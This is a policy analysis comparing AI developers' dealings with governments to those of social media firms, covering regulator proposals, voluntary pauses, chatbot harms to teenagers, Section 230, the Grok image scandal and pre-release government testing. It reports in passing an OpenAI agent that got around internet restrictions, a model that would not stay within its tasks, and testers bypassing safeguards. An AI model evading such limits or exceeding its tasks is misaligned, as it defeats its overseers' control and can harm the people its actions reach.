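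In the autumn of 2026, the US government was more sceptical about the dangers of AI than most of the large AI companies were. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would let China get ahead, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. By contrast, officials had complained that social media companies played down the danger of their products.

### Whose authority developers accept

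Altman's record shows that a company's view of outside authority can change greatly while its view of the risk stays roughly the same. In May 2023 he told the Senate that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023: *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). His first recommendation was a licensing agency.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about competition with China. When senators asked how requiring government approval before release would affect the American position, he said it would be "disastrous". Tech Brew (2025) contrasted this answer with his testimony two years earlier. Lima-Strong (2025), introducing the transcript for Tech Policy Press, noted that Altman was also lukewarm about having the government's standards institute set AI standards. Altman said the industry did not need this, though it could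 help. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The models had become more capable in those two years, so the risk had hardly shrunk. But the party in power had changed, and so had the mood of the committee, which Fortune (2025) described as largely friendly and deferential. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". A kinder reading is that Altman still feared the technology but had come to fear a Chinese lead more. On either reading, a government that had relied on his 2023 position would have lost its partner within two years.

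In July 2026 Altman again called for an outside authority, this time in the *Financial Times*. Amodei had published a proposal in June, and Hassabis published his on July 14. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans, each of which borrows from an existing regulator.

| Proposal | Model | Who would decide | When it would bind companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency that can block a release | From the first day |
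| Hassabis, July 2026 | FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices US brokers | An expert body under federal oversight | After a voluntary period |
| Altman, July 2026 | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies | Through access to models and markets |

Hassabis gave the most detail about how his proposed testing body would work. Developers would hand over their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the leading companies would pay for the tests. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, though until then a company could presumably ignore a bad result.

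The timing of these proposals makes it harder to tell whether they reflect concern about the risks. The three men published them within about five weeks, during which the government suspended access to Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that ad hoc dealings with the government were not sustainable. A company facing unpredictable orders has business reasons to prefer a predictable procedure, even if it thinks the risk is small. No American agency was holding back models in 2023, so Altman's call for licensing that year is better evidence that he believed in the risks than his 2026 proposal is.

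In his November essay, Amodei accepted more outside authority than he had in his September essay. He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit fully automated self-improvement and the general pace of progress. He thought states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

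No federal law of this kind existed by early December 2026. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with Trump in September, but it was voluntary. The Associated Press said it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

### Pauses and withheld releases

In 2026 developers several times held back a model or stopped work on one. The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and the staggered release of GPT-5.6 reveal little about what the companies believed, since the government had ordered the first and requested the second. Other cases were closer to voluntary:

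- In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It withheld the model from general sale and gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.
- In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Some of its largest training runs stayed on hold for longer. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and also its unreleased Astra model, which posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.
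- In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.
- On September 28, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

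Outsiders can only guess how much most of these decisions cost. A training pause leaves existing products on sale, so the company mainly loses time against its competitors. Shelving a finished model costs more, because the company has already paid to train it and gives up the sales. But OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 for commercial reasons alone, since a model that goes beyond its instructions is a poor product, and a business customer might sue if the model damaged its data.

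The Mythos decision is probably the best evidence of sincerity in the list. Anthropic made it before any public disaster, while OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had attacked another company, when it obviously needed to show that it was responding. But calling a model too dangerous to sell is also excellent publicity, and the companies that received Mythos were valuable customers.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, agrees that the company sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. Anthropic's annualised revenue still grew to $65 billion by August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

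Competition limits how much any one developer will give up for safety. If OpenAI slows down and its rivals do not, it loses customers, and the public is not much safer because someone else builds the dangerous model. Every company may therefore prefer a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry in these terms in July. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

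This also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an executive is sincere. An executive who expects competitors never to slow down will make the same offer as one who is truly frightened, which is to slow down if everyone else does.

### Four explanations of the warnings

People who have watched the companies offer four main explanations, and each leads one to expect something different.

- *Sincere concern.* The warnings should have started before there was money at stake and should continue when they are unwelcome. Companies should sometimes hold back when nobody makes them.
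- *Advantage over rivals.* The proposed rules should cost newcomers more than established companies. The warnings should get louder when cheaper competitors catch up, especially those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- *Liability and share sales.* A company that plans to list on the stock market should warn investors about risks in general terms, avoid admitting particular harms in court, and favour laws that protect it from lawsuits.
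- *Pressure from staff.* Company positions should shift after letters and resignations, and most of all where a few hard-to-replace researchers could leave for a competitor.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, is the best-known supporter of the rivalry explanation. He says Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow. He also warned that a regulator would leave models in long queues for approval while China carried on, and called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences.

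Amodei answered in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and spare smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain threshold. Kahn added that San Francisco has strict food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. His example is a fair reply to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but AI regulators, unlike restaurant inspectors, need to understand a technology that only a few companies can build.

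Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, makes a narrower criticism in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's September essay. He agrees that the risks are real and that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few dominant companies writing the rules and setting the pace for everyone, which he calls a cartel. Two days later, he told an investment summit that Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules should raise red flags, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026).

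Competing companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to restrict output, and lawyers have warned that this could break American competition law. Amodei wants the government to consider an antitrust exemption for work on safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks one is unnecessary, according to Infocom.

Companies on both sides of this argument, including Gomez's company, Cohere, would gain if their own view prevailed. When the US government blocked Anthropic's models in June, Cohere received a "huge number" of enquiries from businesses looking for alternatives, its chief AI officer said in BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*.

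Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the AI companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable, and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thought the companies had some real safety concerns, but found the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious" because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price.

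### Which facts help to decide between them

The early warnings are good evidence that developers' fear is real and was not invented to protect their businesses. Altman wrote his blog post in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei gave his warning in 2016, before Anthropic existed. But a founder can sincerely believe in the danger and still favour the version of a rule that suits his company, so the warnings are little evidence of whether the rules founders support are fair.

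The exemptions for small companies weaken Sacks's argument but do not fully answer it. A start-up with 20 employees was never much of a threat to Anthropic. Companies just behind the frontier are more serious competitors, and Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by only a little over four months, as Tom's Hardware reported. Hassabis's tests would cover open-weight models too. That might be justified, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company could support this rule for safety or commercial reasons, so its support cannot show which reason motivated it.

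Altman's reversal on licensing in 2025 does not fit two of the explanations well. Someone who acted on fear alone would not have dropped his main safeguard as the models improved. If heproposed licensing to keep out rivals, it is odd that he abandoned it in front of a committee so friendly to his industry. Perhaps he had concluded that a licence would slow OpenAI more than it would protect it. The simplest explanation is that he adjusts his requests to what the government of the day wants to hear.

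Amodei's position on lawsuits is hard to explain as self-protection. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing by the time of his September essay. A company preparing to list would benefit from a law that made compliance a defence against lawsuits, or from a single federal rule that overrode state rules. Amodei opposed such a defence and, for most safety rules, also opposed a federal override. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that some readers still saw the essay as marketing ahead of the listing. But the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry.

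There is reasonable evidence of pressure from staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter within about a day of its publication. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly the week before Amodei's September essay, saying that people in the industry feared AI could kill everyone. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

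Staff had also become much freer to speak. According to The Hill, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2024 letter about risk and confidentiality agreements, and six withheld their names. Two years later, executives were signing alongside their engineers, so it is hard to say who was pressuring whom.

Much of what the companies do could be motivated by fear, ambition or plans to sell shares. Any of these might lead a developer to praise Hassabis's plan, invite evaluators in or ask for American leadership. The same is true of Amodei's support for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He regards the restrictions as a condition of slowing down safely, but they would also hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

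Developers' motives are probably mixed, and differ between companies and between people in the same company. For a government, it matters more that they have recognised risks most readily where doing so was compatible with their business. Harm to young users is a useful comparison because the company's own product is the immediate cause and the injured people can sue.

### Harm to young chatbot users

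In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the suicide that April of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, he had confided in ChatGPT for months, and its replies discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had stepped in.

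OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In court that November it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Any company might defend a lawsuit this way, but OpenAI's executives talk freely about future catastrophes while its lawyers contest a harm that a family says has already happened.

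In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they measured and limited the harm that companion-style chatbots could do to children. It also asked how they made money from users' engagement. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the companies had a legal duty to answer.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. As with the Instagram research in 2021, the public learned of the problem from a leak.

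OpenAI has been more open about risks to its users than Facebook was. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Facebook never volunteered a similar figure about teenage girls. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models.

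But protections for teenagers have come slowly. Senator Ossoff raised the risks to children with Altman in 2023. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine lawsuit, and a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, almost four years after it first released the chatbot. According to Kahn, the teen version restricts romantic conversations, adds safeguards around self-harm and eating disorders, and reminds users to take breaks. Users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's software judges to be under 18, get it automatically.

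Developers have some defensible reasons for treating the two kinds of risk differently. A biological attack could kill far more people than a badly designed chatbot, and it makes sense to prepare for one before it happens. But the difference in treatment also suits developers commercially. Few customers pay for help building weapons, so refusing such requests loses them little revenue, whereas long, emotionally involving conversations keep people using a product. Hassabis's proposed body would test for cyber, biological and deceptive behaviour, but child safety is not on the list.

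## What differs between the two industries besides attitude

AI developers may get on better with governments than social media companies did because their leaders think differently about risk, but they are also in a different position. A developer can give officials a finished model to test, whereas Facebook had nothing similar to hand over in 2010, whatever its managers thought about oversight. If that difference explains why AI developers cooperate, they may stop cooperating when their position changes.

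### Six differences in circumstances

| Circumstance | Social media platforms | Frontier developers | Likely effect on developers' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When governments acted | Mostly a decade or more after launch | Within months of ChatGPT's release | Encourages it, because the rules are still open |
| Where the harm appears | Across billions of posts | Partly in a few models that officials can test | Encourages it, but only for risks that tests can find |
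| Protection from lawsuits and regulation | Section 230 and the First Amendment | Unsettled, probably weaker | Encourages testing, but also denial in court |
| Governments' own interest | Mostly as users and advertisers | As buyers, and as rivals of other states | Encourages it, but makes governments less willing to restrict AI |
| Number of companies | A few very large ones | A few at the frontier, with others close behind | Little difference |
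| Who employs the experts | Mostly the companies, though outsiders could study public posts | Mostly the companies | Makes officials more dependent on cooperation |

Governments began regulating AI sooner after it reached the public than they did social media. The EU's strictest platform rules took effect in 2023, nineteen years after Facebook launched, but its powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT launched. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

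Companies gain more from talking to officials when the officials are still working out what the rules mean, so early government action encourages cooperation. However, although governments acted early in terms of years, AI was already widely used by then. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users ten months before those EU powers began.

Ease of testing is probably the most important practical difference. The harm a social media platform does depends on what billions of people post, how the software ranks it and who sees it, so officials cannot find it by examining one file. A model's hacking ability is easier to examine because testers can give the model a piece of software and see whether it finds a way in. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Providing these versions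 takes staff time and may cause a delay, but it doesn't threaten a developer's main source of revenue, as a limit on endless feeds would threaten a platform's.

This advantage disappears for some of the most common harms. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot, for instance, develops over months of conversation, and a short test before release would probably miss it. For such harms, AI developers are in much the same position as social media platforms were.

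The number of companies probably explains little of the difference between the two industries, since officials had only a few major companies to reach in each. Five AI developers had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and four platforms set up the shared database of terrorist images in 2016.

Expertise is scarcer in AI than in social media. University researchers could learn a lot about platforms from public posts, at least until the companies restricted access, but few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model. In 2026, CAISI chose as its director Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country for the job, but lost it after four days. White House officials had worried about his Anthropic ties, according to *Google,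 Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

The government therefore needs people from these companies but has trouble trusting them. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the EU has appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists to support its AI Office. The panel should help, though outside advisers can't replace full-time staff.

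### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local councillor, and it invents a conviction for fraud. If the councillor sues, the developer might argue that the answer came from the chatbot's training data and the user's question. The councillor would reply that nobody had accused her of fraud before the chatbot produced its answer.

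Most of the lawyers who have commented think the councillor has the better argument. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Section 230's protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", though no court had settled the point. According to GZERO Media, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 hearing. Brown Political Review notes that the two politicians who wrote Section 230 also oppose extending it to chatbots.

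Veronica Arias of the University of Pennsylvania disagrees. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises her argument that a model is not a speaker, because all its content comes from third parties. She wants policymakers rather than courts to decide how the law applies. Her argument is strongest when a model repeats something from its training data, and much weaker for the invented conviction, which no third party wrote.

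The courts have moved cautiously. In two cases against Meta, *Forrest* (2024) and *Bouck* (2026), a federal court in California considered generative tools that enhance or revise content such as advertisements. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court distinguished between publishing material and contributing enough to it to lose Section 230 protection, and treated the dividing line as a question of fact for each case. Many of the first chatbot lawsuits avoid this question because they rest on legal theories that do not depend on Section 230, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

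Congress can amend Section 230, but it cannot override the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and ranks posts under its own content rules. The Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers have similar protection. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. The parties later settled the case, which concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

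A developer would have difficulty claiming both Section 230 protection and its own free speech rights, because the first requires it to say that the words were someone else's and the second that they were its own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. A developer could instead rely on its users' right to receive information, which does not require it to be the speaker.

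Weaker protection gives AI developers a reason to test their products and keep records, since they may have to defend their decisions to a jury. This could make them look more conscientious than the platforms were at the same age. But weaker protection also gives them a reason to deny responsibility for particular injuries, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, and to ask for legal protection in return for their cooperation.

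### Governments as customers and rivals

Governments want AI for their own use in a way they never wanted social media. AI models can help them analyse intelligence, write military software and attack other countries' computer networks. Politicians used Facebook to campaign, but armies did not need it. The US government treated TikTok as a security risk because a Chinese company owned it, but TikTok was an exception among the large platforms.

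Fox Business reports that CAISI's safety-testing agreements are also supposed to give the government a clear picture of international AI competition. An official may therefore worry that delaying a dangerous American model would help China, a concern that was never a serious objection to making Instagram safer.

Government purchasing gives officials another way to influence developers. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that he considered ideologically biased. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* suggests that companies signed testing agreements in 2026 partly to avoid the treatment Anthropic had received from the Pentagon. That inference may be wrong, but a company that hopes for government contracts has a reason to cooperate.

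### How states and AI companies depend on each other

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that scholars too often treat states and AI companies as natural opponents. They define power as the ability of a state or a company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They ask whether each side's actions strengthen or weaken the other, and list the political, economic and technical means involved. This gives four combinations, and they illustrate each with one case study.

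Many of the means they list can work in both directions:

- A state can give a developer priority access to chips, electricity and public computing power, or restrict that access.
- A state can shield a company from competition law, or use that law to break it up.
- A company can supply military and surveillance tools and add to economic growth, or threaten to move if the rules become too strict.
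- A company can obey regulation and ask for more of it, or keep the details of its models secret so that officials struggle to supervise them.

This kind of dependence can produce cooperation without shared values. A developer that needs electricity for a new data centre has a reason to answer officials' questions, though officials who want the data centre built also have a reason to limit their questions. The risk of weak scrutiny is greatest for small countries. Singh and Reuel note that technology contributed 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024, which could make its government reluctant to upset the companies responsible.

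They also count a public request for regulation as a way of strengthening the state. Their example is Zuckerberg's February 2020 article in the *Financial Times*, so by this measure Facebook was a partner too.

The study is better at showing how dependence works than at measuring it. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no figures for changes in power, concentrate on a few large powers and leave out how each side later responds to the other. They also admit that they cannot tell whether a company intends to weaken a state. This limit matters most here because it leaves attitude out of the analysis.

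The apparent difference between the two industries may reflect only which examples the researchers picked. Their example of a company that weakens states is Meta, whose platforms Russian operatives used during the 2016 American election, while their example of one that strengthens a state is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In one passage they also describe Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project, as an intended investment by the Department of Energy, though private companies had pledged the money.

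### Companies that belong to both industries

Three American groups run large platforms and also train frontier models: Meta, Google, and Elon Musk's companies (xAI bought X in March 2025). They allow a rough test of what causes cooperation. If working on AI makes people take risks more seriously, all three should cooperate on AI much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If cooperation depends on the attitude of a company's leaders, each company should behave similarly in both businesses. If circumstances matter most, each should cooperate where doing so would hurt its interests little or where refusing would hurt them a lot.

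Meta's record is evidence against the idea that working on AI changes a company's attitude. On July 18, 2025, it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*) and objected that the code went far beyond the law (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*).

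AI developers gave up little by signing the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta declined these benefits by not signing, but still had to obey the AI Act.

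Meta also had no testing agreement with CAISI when the other large American developers had one. The US government was reportedly still pressing it to share its models in June 2026 (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). But in November Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with Britain's data protection regulator for its new Muse product (ICO, 2026, *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*). Seven weeks earlier, Ofcom had opened an investigation into whether Meta properly assessed the risks of a new Instagram feature before launching it.

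Meta's practice of publishing some models might explain its refusal to sign the European code. The AI Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some of the documentation that developers otherwise owe the AI Office. By October 2026, Meta had not said whether it would publish its newest model, Muse Wonder (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). A company that expects the exemption has less use for a code that simplifies documentation. However, the French developer Mistral also publishes models and did sign the code, so openness cannot be the whole explanation.

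Google signed the full code and agreed to let CAISI test its models, but it has been less accommodating as a platform company. In January 2025 it told the European Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, and its trade association has sued to block state laws on children's safety online. The same executives run both businesses, so a general attitude to government doesn't explain the difference well.

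xAI fell somewhere in between. It signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, with a statement that it "supports AI safety", quoted in The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It later agreed to testing by CAISI as well. On the evidence of those two decisions, xAI would count as a partner.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok could post the altered pictures publicly from its own X account. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over eight days. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images the group found showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women.

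Some of the victims were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample, so the true number could be quite different.

X at first blamed users, as platforms usually had, although the company's own model had made the pictures. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship", according to a BBC report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. X then limited the tool to paying subscribers, which Prime Minister Keir Starmer called "not a solution" (Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*).

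Governments reacted within days. Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend of January 10–11, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26, and Britain's data protection regulator followed on February 3.

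British law treated the same picture differently depending on where a user made it. Ofcom could investigate X because people share content there. But Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if it talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the internet and cannot produce pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, most images it makes without searching fall outside the rules on illegal content. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app.

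The company restricted the app anyway after talking to the regulator. In October Ofcom said that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had blocked users from generating images of real people in revealing clothes and had later stopped British users from making pornography with the app. Ofcom credits these changes to its "engagement" with the company. But the company was also under pressure, because two countries had just blocked Grok and ministers were promising tougher laws. Reuters also found Grok still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

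Neither of the two main investigations had produced a decision by early December 2026. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports that EU law required it to publish. One of those reports called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites a newspaper report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI signed a European chapter on safety while the team was that small.

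### What the three companies show about attitude

This comparison gives little support to the idea that AI work makes a company cooperative. Meta refused the code that Google signed, and X handled the Grok images much as a platform might have handled a scandal over users' posts. A company-wide attitude would explain Meta's dealings with Brussels fairly well, but not why Google behaved differently as a platform and as a developer.

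Circumstances explain more of the companies' behavior than attitude does. xAI let officials test for dangers that few customers would pay for, but it was slow to give up an image tool that it was selling to subscribers. Social media platforms likewise cooperated more readily on terrorist videos than on endless feeds. Still, Meta and Google made opposite choices about the same code in the same month. Their circumstances don't seem different enough to explain that, so their leaders' views probably mattered too.

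Three companies are too few to show how much attitude depends on the company rather than the industry. They differ in many ways, and Zuckerberg and Musk have so much control over theirs that a company's attitude may be one man's opinion. The comparison can disprove the idea that AI developers cooperate simply because they are AI developers, since one or two exceptions are enough to disprove it. It shows much less about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no long record of running social media platforms to compare with their conduct on AI.

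Watching the same leader as circumstances change would be more informative. Altman's reversal on licensing is close to such a case, and it suggests that circumstances matter more than attitude, though he is only one executive.

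## Government testing of models before release

A developer can let government staff test a new model before releasing it to the public. No social media platform offered anything similar. Pre-release testing has become the main form of cooperation between AI developers and governments, and officials have learned a lot from it, especially about hacking. But the developer makes most of the decisions in the process, including whether to release the model.

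### How a test works

British and American testers follow roughly the same steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The company and the testing body settle terms for access and confidentiality | Both, and either can decline |
| Access | The company provides a model, often with weaker safeguards | The company |
| Tests | Officials measure dangerous abilities and try to get past the safeguards | The testing body, within the time and access it has |
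| Report | Testers send their findings to the company and to other officials | The testing body, though confidentiality terms limit what it can publish |
| Fixes | Engineers change the model or the software around it | The company |
| Release | The model goes to selected customers or to everyone | The company, unless the government steps in as it did in June 2026 |

Testers need different versions of a model for different purposes. Suppose officials want to know whether a model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The public version will probably refuse, which doesn't show whether it could help. So the developer supplies a version that refuses less, and the testers try it on a simulated network. They then measure how much work it takes to get the same help from the public version, with its safeguards on. A very capable model whose safeguards take experts weeks to bypass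 might be safer to release than a weaker model whose safeguards can be bypassed in ten minutes.

Access to the model is the most important step because it limits every later one. A company can keep its promise of access by handing over a model a few days before launch, but this leaves almost no time for fixes. It can also withhold the version without safeguards or change the model after the tests.

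### Britain's early trouble getting access

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. The British government launched a testing body, now UK AISI, at the same time. The agreement did not specify which models it covered or how early the testers would get access to them.

Five months later it had produced little. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult in practice. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in each country. UK AISI's first results, published that May, covered five unnamed models that the public could already use.

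Access improved quickly after that. Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Some of the early trouble was probably practical, since the testers were new and neither side had worked out how to share an unreleased model securely. But if the companies had kept refusing, Britain could only have complained.

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the two governments' testers examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods, which they said was consistent with earlier research on other systems. The joint report came out about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

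### The reporting duty of 2023 and its repeal

For a short time, American developers also had a legal duty to report to the government. President Joe Biden created it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It applied to companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. These companies had to report the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

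This was a fairly narrow duty to share information. The company ran the tests itself and did not have to hand over the model or wait for permission to release it. In January 2024 the White House said developers had begun to report. The Commerce Department proposed a rule that September to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, and critics thought Biden had stretched the law. Congress had never passed a law requiring these reports, so a new president could end the requirement without its approval.

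The voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the change of government that ended the legal duty, because companies and officials both wanted the testing to continue. This is a point in favour of voluntary arrangements. However, MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to match the new administration's priorities.

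Still, Biden's order legally required developers to report, and no later federal arrangement for testing has done so. In October 2026 the Trump administration did declare that companies must report security incidents involving their models, but it specified no penalty for failing to report, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

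### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, outlines the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can examine models before and after release, do joint research with the companies and test in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part, and a group of national security experts from across government gives regular feedback.

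By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that had not yet been released. The figure combines tests done before and after release, and NIST did not say how many found a serious problem or led a company to make changes. NIST described the intended result as "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI cannot require any.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

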